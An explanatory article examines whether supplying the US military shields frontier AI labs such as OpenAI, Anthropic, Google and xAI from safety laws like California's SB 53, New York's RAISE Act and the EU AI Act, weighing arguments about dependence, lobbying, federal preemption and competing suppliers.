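# Defense work as political protection for AI labs against regulation

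## What protection means and how AI labs came to supply the military

Defense work as political protection is the idea that an AI company gains shelter from regulation once it becomes an important supplier to the armed forces. The debate is mostly about the United States, where a handful of companies build the most capable AI models and sell them to the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The same companies now face the first laws that aim to make such models safer. Some analysts expect these companies to become too useful for Congress or the executive branch to punish hard, as Lockheed Martin and Boeing already are. Others think companies this important to national defense should face lighter rules. Still others expect defense work to leave AI companies less protected, because the state can gain more control over a company that supplies its military.

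A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. A prime contractor, or prime, is a company that contracts directly with the Defense Department and manages the subcontractors. The five largest are Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. They receive about a third of the department's yearly contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, told about two dozen industry executives at the Pentagon to plan for deep and lasting cuts, and two decades of mergers turned more than 75 firms into five.

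Because so few large suppliers are left, the government would struggle if it lost one. An essential supplier is one that the government believes it cannot replace quickly, and officials act on that belief whether or not it is true. Much of the argument about AI labs depends on whether any of them will become essential.

### Four kinds of protection

"Protection" can mean several different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another. Suppose a state law obliges AI companies to report dangerous failures of their models, and a lab that supplies the military keeps one quiet. The lab might benefit in four ways:

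- An *exemption* is a rule that by its own text does not apply to defense work or defense suppliers. The reporting law might leave out any failure that happens on a military network.
- *Non-enforcement* means that a rule applies, but officials decline to enforce it or try to stop others from doing so. The state's attorney general might learn of the failure and file no suit, or the federal government might go to court to block the suit.
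- *Legislative shelter* means that legislators block, weaken or override rules that would bind the company. Congress might pass a statute that overrides the state's reporting law, which lawyers call preemption.
- A *softened penalty* is a punishment lighter than the one that a company the government could do without would receive. A court might fine the lab while the Pentagon spares it suspension and debarment, the temporary or longer exclusion of a company from new federal contracts.

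An exemption is the easiest form of protection to find because it is written in the statute. Non-enforcement is harder to detect, since it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a prosecutor dropped a case to please the Pentagon or because the case was weak. Claims of non-enforcement therefore usually rest on what officials said or on comparisons with companies that had no military customers. Contract revenue alone is not protection, because a lab can earn a great deal from the Pentagon and still obey every rule that binds its competitors.

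Governments deal with these companies both as buyers and as regulators. As a buyer, the government negotiates a contract with one company, and either side can walk away, whereas as a regulator it makes and enforces laws that bind every company they cover, including those that have never sold it anything. The Anthropic dispute of 2026 began with the government as a buyer, in a disagreement over which military uses the contract would allow. It led the Pentagon to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk, a decision that a federal appeals court upheld in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

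A company is protected when its buyer's interests shape the regulator's decisions. This happens more easily when the buyer and the regulator belong to the same government, or even the same department. It is harder when the Pentagon is the buyer and the regulator is a state attorney general or a European agency, which is roughly the situation in AI safety.

### From weapons bans to classified networks

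For most of the 2010s the leading AI companies avoided working with the military, at least in public. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to put the startup's technology to military use. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google did not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that the company would not develop AI for weapons. The program continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military business, worked on it, as did Amazon Web Services and, eventually, Anthropic.

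OpenAI and Meta had both prohibited military use of their models, and Anthropic had built its model Claude to be "harmless". By late November 2024, all three had announced that military work was acceptable and were pursuing it, according to Hays (2024) in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*. Meta opened its Llama models that month to defense agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, and Google removed the weapons ban from its AI principles in February 2025. Both dates come from the blogger Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, though the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also puts Google's change in 2025.

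The reasons Hays collected for the change were mostly about money. Building generative AI was very expensive, investors wanted returns, and the Pentagon pays over many years. Erica Brescia, an investor at Redpoint Ventures, said that defense contracts offer "long-term opportunities for growth and market defensibility". Layoffs across the technology industry had also made employees less willing to protest, and a business-friendly administration was about to take office. Nobody in Hays's account gave protection from regulation as a motive. This is weak evidence, because executives would be unlikely to admit it to a reporter, but the commercial reasons seem sufficient on their own. Defense work could still protect the labs from regulation as a by-product.

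The first large agreements came the next summer. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contract awards to leading American AI companies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award of up to $200 million for work that included AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The department may spend far less than the maximum.

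Everyday use grew quickly after that. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for office work and similar tasks. It offered Google's Gemini, and on August 31, 2026 the department added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. James Mazol, a senior official, told a conference in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that by the time of the conference 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million used it nearly every day. All of this work is unclassified, including work with the version of ChatGPT that the Pentagon approved after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military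 gets its own ChatGPT today*).

Access to classified networks counts for more in an argument about essential suppliers, because fewer companies can get it and the work is closer to actual operations. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that Claude was the first model on classified networks. At the end of February 2026, as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that the department also planned a working group in which leaders of the frontier labs would discuss policy with officials and cloud providers.

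The current list dates from May 1, 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". SpaceX is on the list because it has owned xAI since February 2026. Reflection is a young AI developer, and the other four are better known for chips, software and cloud computing than for frontier models. The approval covers Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic's absence made the headline of DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

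Replacing Anthropic took months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 10 and that the Pentagon expected to finish by the end of that month. ChatGPT and Grok now run in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield software, which grew out of the project that Google left. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had relied on a single model and said that it wanted several. He had good reason to present the switch as painless, but if it went roughly as well as he said, no single lab was an essential supplier in 2026 in the way that the only builder of a particular fighter jet is.

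The sums are also small by the standards of the big prime contractors. By the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' count, nine AI companies, including some with large stakes in the labs, had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defense work in the last fiscal year, out of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, but it is still far below that of the five big primes. The terms of the labs' agreements are harder to judge than the amounts because the Pentagon has published little about them. Some of what outsiders know comes from contract records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Drawing on those records, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and all four labs that won the 2025 awards.

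### The safety rules that protection could weaken

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI safety, only bills. President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government 30 days to review new models before release, but compliance is voluntary. The binding rules come from two states and the European Union, and one of the state laws has not quite taken effect.

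California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, so private parties can't enforce the law if that office decides not to act.

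New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like the California law, it centers on a published safety plan, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the attorney general brings the case.

The EU's AI Act applies to American labs because they offer their models in Europe. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines of up to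 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These penalties differ greatly in size. A company with $14 billion in yearly turnover, about the rate Dubach gives for Anthropic in February 2026, could face a European fine of up to $420 million. The California maximum for one violation is 1/200 of the ceiling on a single Pentagon award from July 2025. A lab could easily pay that, so in California and New York it would probably want to escape the duties more than the fines. Those duties are to publish a plan that outsiders can hold the company to and to tell officials when something has gone wrong.

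Two state attorneys general and the Commission enforce these laws. The Pentagon administers none of them, and the enforcers do not depend on the labs for American military software. Any protection would have to come through Congress, the federal courts, pressure from Washington or wording already in the laws. Industry arguments have nonetheless begun to link regulation with defense. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leading AI companies are "framing too much regulation as a national security liability". Does supplying the military make rules like these harder to apply?

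## The argument that defense work shields AI labs

Critics of military spending on AI think that it does. Their claims fit together as a chain of five steps:

1. The military comes to depend on a few labs.
2. Officials, legislators and local economies acquire a stake in those labs.
3. Opponents of any rule that slows a lab can then describe the rule as harmful to defense.
4. Officials intervene on the lab's behalf, or regulators expect them to and hold back.
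5. The lab learns that violations are cheap.

Much of the evidence for the early steps comes from *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report by Toh and Ayoub (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds figures on money and staff movement. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper by the anthropologist González (2024) for Brown University's Costs of War project, covers the wider change. It describes a military-industrial complex that is expanding rapidly from Washington to Silicon Valley. Chen, Park and Pasternack (2025) make the claim about protection most plainly in *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. They write that tech companies are "better able to shield themselves from oversight" as they become more entwined with national security.

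Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance. The evidence is also much better for some steps than for others.

### Eisenhower's warning and "too big to fail"

In his farewell address of January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, said that a vast, permanent arms industry was new to Americans. He thought the country needed it, but he asked them to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by what he called the military-industrial complex. A company can gain unsought influence because soldiers, workers and legislators come to rely on it, so the five-step argument can hold even if no lab plots for protection or wants it.

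Eisenhower worried mainly about the influence of arms makers on public spending and policy. The idea that a company can become too important to punish comes more from banking. In 1984 federal regulators rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the largest American banks, and Representative Stewart McKinney said at a hearing that the country now had a new kind of bank, one "too big to fail". The phrase became common after the 2008 financial crisis.

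As chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, Lina Khan applied this argument to Boeing, a prime contractor, in March 2024. She said in a speech covered by Bloomberg Law that Boeing had become too big to fail after buying up its domestic competitors (*FTC’s Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It ‘Too Big to Fail’*, 2024). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, replied in *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as National Champion* (2024) that she had ignored the economics of the commercial aircraft business, which has traditionally had room for only two viable producers in the world. If that is right, Boeing's position owes less to government favor than Khan thought, though the government would still find it hard to let the company fail.

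"Too big to fail" means that the government will spend money, or arrange a takeover, to keep a company alive. The argument about AI labs is mostly that the government will not enforce rules against them, and a fair label for it would be "too strategic to regulate". That phrase is not established, and people who hold this view about AI companies use other words. Khan spoke of "national champions", which Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan* (2024), a law firm's summary of the same speech, defines as large firms in strategic industries that are protected from certain forms of regulation. She thought such a policy was especially unsuited to AI.

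Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) use the same term in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, where they argue that relying on "unregulated AI national champions" would endanger national security. They take "unregulated" to mean free of rules on market structure, such as a ban on one company owning both the cloud and the models that run on it, and they accept that ordinary laws on workplace safety or tax would still apply. Their paper therefore supports the claim that strategic companies gain market power, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a state could enforce a safety law against one.

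A government can rescue a company and still enforce rules against it. Congress rescued the large banks in 2008 and then put them under stricter supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the Texas Law Review, similarly treats the importance of technology platforms as a reason to regulate them more. It argues that regulators have given too little thought to what would happen if these firms failed, and it recommends the rules that followed the financial crisis as a template.

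The opposite combination, non-enforcement without rescue, is at least as likely for an AI lab. Officials might ask a state to drop a lawsuit against a useful lab and still let the lab go bankrupt a year later, because its engineers would find jobs elsewhere and its competitors would take over its contracts. A rescue costs billions of dollars and needs public approval, whereas a phone call or a legal brief costs almost nothing. So non-enforcement may require the government to depend on a lab much less than a rescue would.

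In 2013 Eric Holder, then attorney general, told a Senate committee that some banks had grown so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, because charges might hurt the wider economy. Regulators who fear a company's collapse may avoid any action that could cause it. They might likewise hesitate to impose a penalty on an AI lab if it were severe enough to interrupt a service that the military uses every day.

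### Dependence on a few suppliers

Federal AI contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2023, almost entirely because of the Defense Department, according to Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026). Toh and Ayoub concluded from procurement records that much of the money so far has gone to a handful of tech firms. The two that have grown fastest are Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons. Palantir's defense revenue grew by 54% in the typical year between 2016 and 2025, and Anduril's by 143%. In 2025, the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

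Some start-ups also depend on these companies. Saildrone, which builds unmanned boats, and Shield AI, which builds software for drones, both rely on Palantir for key components, so Palantir benefits even when a start-up wins the contract. González, who compares the defense boom to the California Gold Rush, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many start-ups will fail. If he is right, the military could end up with fewer suppliers than it has now. Toh and Ayoub likewise warn that the shift to AI "may end up replacing one form of market concentration with another".

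In fiscal year 2025, Palantir had $903 million in defense revenue and Anduril had $912 million, against $76 billion for Lockheed Martin. Neither Palantir nor Anduril is a frontier lab. The awards that four labs won in July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 1% of what Lockheed Martin received in a single year. Revenue is a poor measure of dependence, since a cheap component can be hard to replace. But the evidence on concentration mostly concerns companies that build software around other companies' models, and the argument holds only if that evidence also applies to the companies that build the models.

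The military may find an AI lab much easier to replace than a company like Palantir. Before its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave the military access to Claude through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Afterwards the Pentagon replaced Claude but kept Palantir's Maven Smart System, with other models inside it. If any AI company is an essential supplier today, Palantir is a better candidate than any lab. The assumption most likely to fail at this step is that an installed model is as hard to remove as the system around it.

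### Officials and legislators with a stake

The evidence is strongest on the ties between government and the industry. The Bulletin lists several senior officials with industry backgrounds. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Michael Obadal left a senior post at Anduril to become under secretary of the Army, a position responsible for the service's purchasing strategy. Toh and Ayoub note that he has promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to recuse himself from most matters that affect the company's finances.

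In 2025 the Army also made four technology executives, from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, lieutenant colonels in a new reserve detachment, where they advise on its AI strategy. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies, but Toh and Ayoub think the executives' advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' products.

The closest tie to a particular AI developer is to Reflection, one of the eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks in 2026. According to the Bulletin, Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner at 1789 Capital, which invested in Reflection, and he led the deal. The other ties are mostly to the defense-tech sector as a whole, or to companies such as Anduril that don't build frontier models.

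AI and defense companies also have connections to Congress. Between 2022 and 2024, the Bulletin's nine AI companies and their employees gave about 60% more in campaign contributions to the members who control Pentagon policy. Toh and Ayoub report that Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025 and Anduril $1.7 million, roughly double and triple their 2020 spending. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX $10.6 million, both slightly less than in 2020. The large defense contractors have also spread production over many congressional districts. Anduril may be doing the same, with factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans for Ohio and Rhode Island. Frontier labs sell software, and it is unclear whether they could give legislators an equally visible reason to defend them.

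Investors also have something to lose. Phenomenal World reports that venture capitalists put about $50 billion into defense technology in 2025, up from $27 billion in 2024. It describes military contracts and patronage as a hedge for AI companies whose ordinary business may not make enough money. This is closer to the rescue idea than to non-enforcement, since the benefit is a steadier income.

The weak point is the assumption that people with a stake in the industry will defend one company. Someone with shares in several defense start-ups may be happy to see a competitor punished. An industry can also gain influence over its own regulation without supplying the military, as crypto has. Toh and Ayoub, who offer crypto as a preview of what defense-tech companies might do, describe how the industry's political fund, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who wanted stricter oversight.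 The industry has since used its influence to push for friendlier federal laws. In August 2025, AI investors and companies, along with OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman, set up a similar fund, Leading the Future, to oppose candidates who want to slow down AI.

### Rules as a threat to defense

Supporters of lighter rules already say that regulation harms the military. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's failure to deter China. According to Toh and Ayoub, AI companies also present their technology as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as uniquely qualified to provide it. The claim to be uniquely qualified matters more for shielding them from regulation, because if any company could provide the technology, a rule that slowed one of them would do the military little harm.

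This way of talking has changed military purchasing. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires contractors to certify their cost and pricing data when there is too little competition to keep prices down. Congress has raised the contract size that triggers this requirement from $100,000 to $10 million, and has exempted companies that don't usually do business with the military. The Pentagon blamed the law for slow contracting and promised to apply it less. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons.

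These examples show that officials will give up safeguards when they believe the military needs speed. But the safeguards were all Pentagon purchasing rules that protected the government itself. A law like SB 53 protects the public, and its enforcers have no weapons program to speed up. It is also harder to present as a burden, because a lab can hardly claim that publishing a safety plan and reporting an incident within 15 days will delay a weapon. A rule that required government approval before release would be easier to attack in this way, so defense work probably gives labs more protection at this step when the rule is stricter.

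The broader argument that regulation would hand the lead in AI to China does not depend on defense contracts. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) traces the argument's use against regulation to a 2020 congressional hearing. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, calls the argument the tech industry's "shield against regulation" and says that Meta uses it, as do defense suppliers such as Palantir. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 law paper, calls giving up regulation to keep the lead over China the "regulation sacrifice". A lab with defense work can make a more specific argument, because its lawyers can name a military program that a rule would disrupt and an official from that program can confirm it.

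### Intervention, or the expectation of it

Officials can help a lab openly, by joining its lawsuit or pressing a regulator to drop a case. Regulators may also expect officials to intervene and never open a case, which leaves much less evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports a "regulatory chill" spreading through the European Union as well as Washington. But regulators can hold back for many reasons, and an industry-wide chill is weak evidence about whether military suppliers get special treatment.

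Chen and colleagues assert the link between defense business and weaker oversight but give no case in which a regulator backed down. Sitaraman and Pascal explain how the link could work. They argue that a contractor that is the only source of a product can demand concessions, charge more and operate "with relative impunity because the government has no alternatives". They add that such a company could withhold its product over a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network and acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld its service to prevent a Ukrainian attack.

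President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also calls for a review of the FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they don't hold back AI innovation, according to Common Wealth. Both moves favor the whole industry, including companies that have never sold anything to the Pentagon, so they show that the government is willing to intervene but not whether defense work is a reason. The Justice Department's intervention for xAI comes closer to showing a link, because it concerned a single lab that supplies the military.

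Antitrust law offers a parallel. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2025, criticized the use of "fearmongering" about economic threats to justify big mergers. In a speech reported by the trade publication PYMNTS, she gave the example of the Trump administration's defense of the merger between Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper Networks. "National champions are too often national chokepoints," she said. Her testimony is unusually good evidence because she had been responsible for enforcing antitrust law. The parallel is limited, though, since a merger is a single federal decision, and an administration that wants to approve one can simply do so.

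The argument assumes that the people who want to help the lab have power over the people who enforce the law, which is only partly true for existing AI safety rules. Officials in Washington have no such power over a state attorney general or the European Commission. The expectation of interference might even encourage a state enforcer to act. The attorneys general of California and New York are elected, and voters who dislike the administration might reward one who sues a company it protects.

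### Violations that cost little

If intervention works once, a lab has reason to count on it again. A rational company weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With a maximum fine of $1 million and a 50% chance that the state enforces it, the expected fine is $500,000. If protection cuts that chance to 5%, the expected fine falls to $50,000. Since a frontier lab could easily pay either sum, the concern must be that protection also shields it from more serious consequences, such as lost contracts or a court order to withdraw a model.

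The evidence comes from suppliers other than AI labs. Toh and Ayoub describe TransDigm, which makes spare parts for aircraft and kept 95% of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 small enough to avoid certifying its prices. It earned $20.8 million in excess profits. Sitaraman and Pascal note that for decades the government has kept making deals with contractors whose projects ran late, went over budget and didn't work, because it had little choice and had already spent so much.

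The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from Silicon Valley, offers a closer comparison. In 2021 it asked AI vendors to fill in worksheets on how they met its principles for responsible AI. Its own review the next year found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes even basic details about how their algorithms worked. The department lacked the staff and tools to check, so it depended on vendors to monitor themselves. The principles were not legally binding, so the vendors broke no law, but the unit was asking for much the same kind of candor as the new state laws require.

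The last step of the argument holds only if government penalties are the main thing that keeps a lab honest, and labs have other reasons to comply. Business customers ask about safety, employees leak, and a hidden incident that comes out later can cost far more than a fine. The Pentagon may also dislike surprises in software it uses.

### Competing suppliers

The most serious objection is that the military's dependence on AI does not give officials a reason to protect any particular lab. Suppose a state attorney general sues a lab for hiding a dangerous failure, and the Pentagon uses the lab's model along with three others. If the lab loses badly, the Pentagon can move the work to the other three, so it has little reason to ask anyone to drop the case. The three competitors, which have paid to comply, may be glad to see it go ahead. Sitaraman and Pascal attribute impunity to the government's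 lack of alternatives, but that explanation doesn't apply to this market.

In 2026 the Pentagon behaved as if it had alternatives to Anthropic. When Hegseth cut off the company, he announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it and gave his own department six months to manage the transition, according to CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The department did depend on Anthropic to some extent, since it could not switch overnight. But an official who is prepared to lose a supplier over contract terms would probably not go to much trouble to protect it from a state regulator.

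Competition among AI suppliers could fade, as it did among prime defense contractors after 1993. While it lasts, it makes regulators less likely to spare a single lab that breaks the rules, but it does much less to prevent lawmakers from shielding all of them. A strict law on frontier models would bind every American lab at once, so the Pentagon could not avoid its effects by switching suppliers, and the labs would have a common interest in opposing it.

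Officials might also protect a lab that they could easily replace, because they like its owner, have invested in it or oppose regulation in general. The military's dependence on the lab would not explain that protection. A company with the same friends in government but no defense contracts could expect the same help, as the cryptocurrency industry's success in Washington suggests.

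## The argument that strategically important labs need lighter rules

Many officials and executives openly argue that some shelter from regulation for AI labs is good policy. They reason that AI will determine which country has the stronger armed forces, so a rule that slows American labs weakens American defense. Because this reasoning applies to every American lab, they mostly ask for legislation that shelters the whole industry.

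### The case for lighter rules

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and spy agencies, and he cautioned European allies against partnering with them. Together, the two warnings amount to a security argument that if hostile governments will use AI as a weapon, a rule that makes the United States lose its lead does military harm. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) collects this speech and many other statements by officials and companies in order to argue against them.

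President Trump had already rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous", and had made American "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the labs used similar language. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

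Supporters add that China will not wait for America to write careful rules. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model that January, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the Biden order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that AI would pose grave threats to national security within two or three years and that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, although he also wanted more oversight.

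The argument extends to state laws because states have been more active than Congress. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 alone (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). OpenAI told the White House that this "patchwork" risked slowing innovation and undermining national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. To deal with the security risks, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Federal security agencies have classified intelligence about Chinese labs and attempts to steal American models, which state attorneys general lack.

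The points about states and security agencies support a single national rulebook, which could be strict or lax. A federal law with demanding tests would end the patchwork of state laws and put the security agencies in charge. Only the claims about military advantage and China are reasons for *lighter* rules. The patchwork is also a smaller problem for frontier labs than the number of state bills suggests, since most of those bills have nothing to do with frontier models. A lab that reported every serious incident within 24 hours would meet the deadlines of both California and New York.

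Companies with plainly commercial interests have also used the argument. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony described American tech companies as a key asset for the country and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Meta has since spent more than $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China. These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, but they explain why people use it against rules that have little to do with defense.

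### Turning the argument into preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. National security was a secondary argument for the measure. Abiri notes that some backers warned the United States would otherwise lose an arms race with China, but Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, mostly argued that state regulation would impede the growth of the market.

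State attorneys general objected to the moratorium, and more than 260 state legislators called it reckless. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the move to strike it, worried that it would leave children and musicians exposed to tech companies. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to fail. Still, a Senate that routinely backs large defense budgets didn't accept that security required the moratorium.

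Republican leaders next tried the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets defense policy. Members often attach unrelated measures to it because Congress passes it every year. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said his colleagues were looking for a way to put a ban on state enforcement into the fiscal 2026 version. Trump endorsed the idea in a post that Quinlan quotes. He complained that state rules threatened economic growth and that some states wanted "Woke AI", and warned that without one federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". He asked Congress to put the standard in the NDAA "or pass a separate Bill".

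That last phrase suggests that the defense act was mainly a convenient way to pass the ban. Trump named no military program that a state law had delayed. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that there was "really no argument to be made" that the measure had anything to do with defense. He overstated this, since the China argument does concern security. But the ban would have covered laws on matters such as deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination, and it is hard to see how enforcing those would weaken the military.

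Lawmakers dropped the provision in early December, which the law firm Fisher Phillips described as a setback to Trump's latest push. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that they did so despite a pressure campaign by the administration. The act that Congress passed contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the policy institute LawAI, many of them meant to speed up adoption. But it also ordered the Pentagon to create a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses and to form a committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in the annual defense bill. Congress has thus used the link between AI and defense to pass AI rules as well as to try to block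 them, though the rules have mostly bound the Pentagon.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. He had announced on social media that there "must be only One Rulebook" if America was to keep leading in AI, MeriTalk reported. Because a president can't cancel a state law by order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told other agencies to use federal broadband money as leverage against states whose AI laws they judged onerous. The order begins by citing national security and a race against adversaries, but the government would have to win in court on other grounds. The order offers ordinary ones, such as interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules.

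### The 2026 proposals

In June 2026 the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which deals with unauthorized digital copies of people) and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Free speech groups objected, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Arguments about security had not persuaded legislators like Blackburn, and the offer seems designed to appeal to their concern for children and artists.

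The same month, a bipartisan group in the House published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use and deploy the models. The draft would also require labs with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

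The bill's rules were not clearly lighter. A lab that broke a federal duty for 30 days could owe as much as $30 million, whereas California might collect $1 million. State attorneys general would also have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling, so that states could not respond to new harms while Congress stalled.

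Both sponsors appealed to national strength, but for different purposes. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the bill would keep the United States in the lead. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited AI's threats to national security as a reason to hold frontier developers accountable. By December, Trahan was backing a revised bill that would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026).

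The defense act for fiscal 2027 has not offered an easy route either. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 in June, but the bill then became entangled in the war in Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July. A week later the House passed its own 216 to 212, under a rule that would also tie it to a disputed bill on voter identification (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The AI provisions LawAI highlights in the committee versions concern matters such as autonomous weapons and AI procurement.

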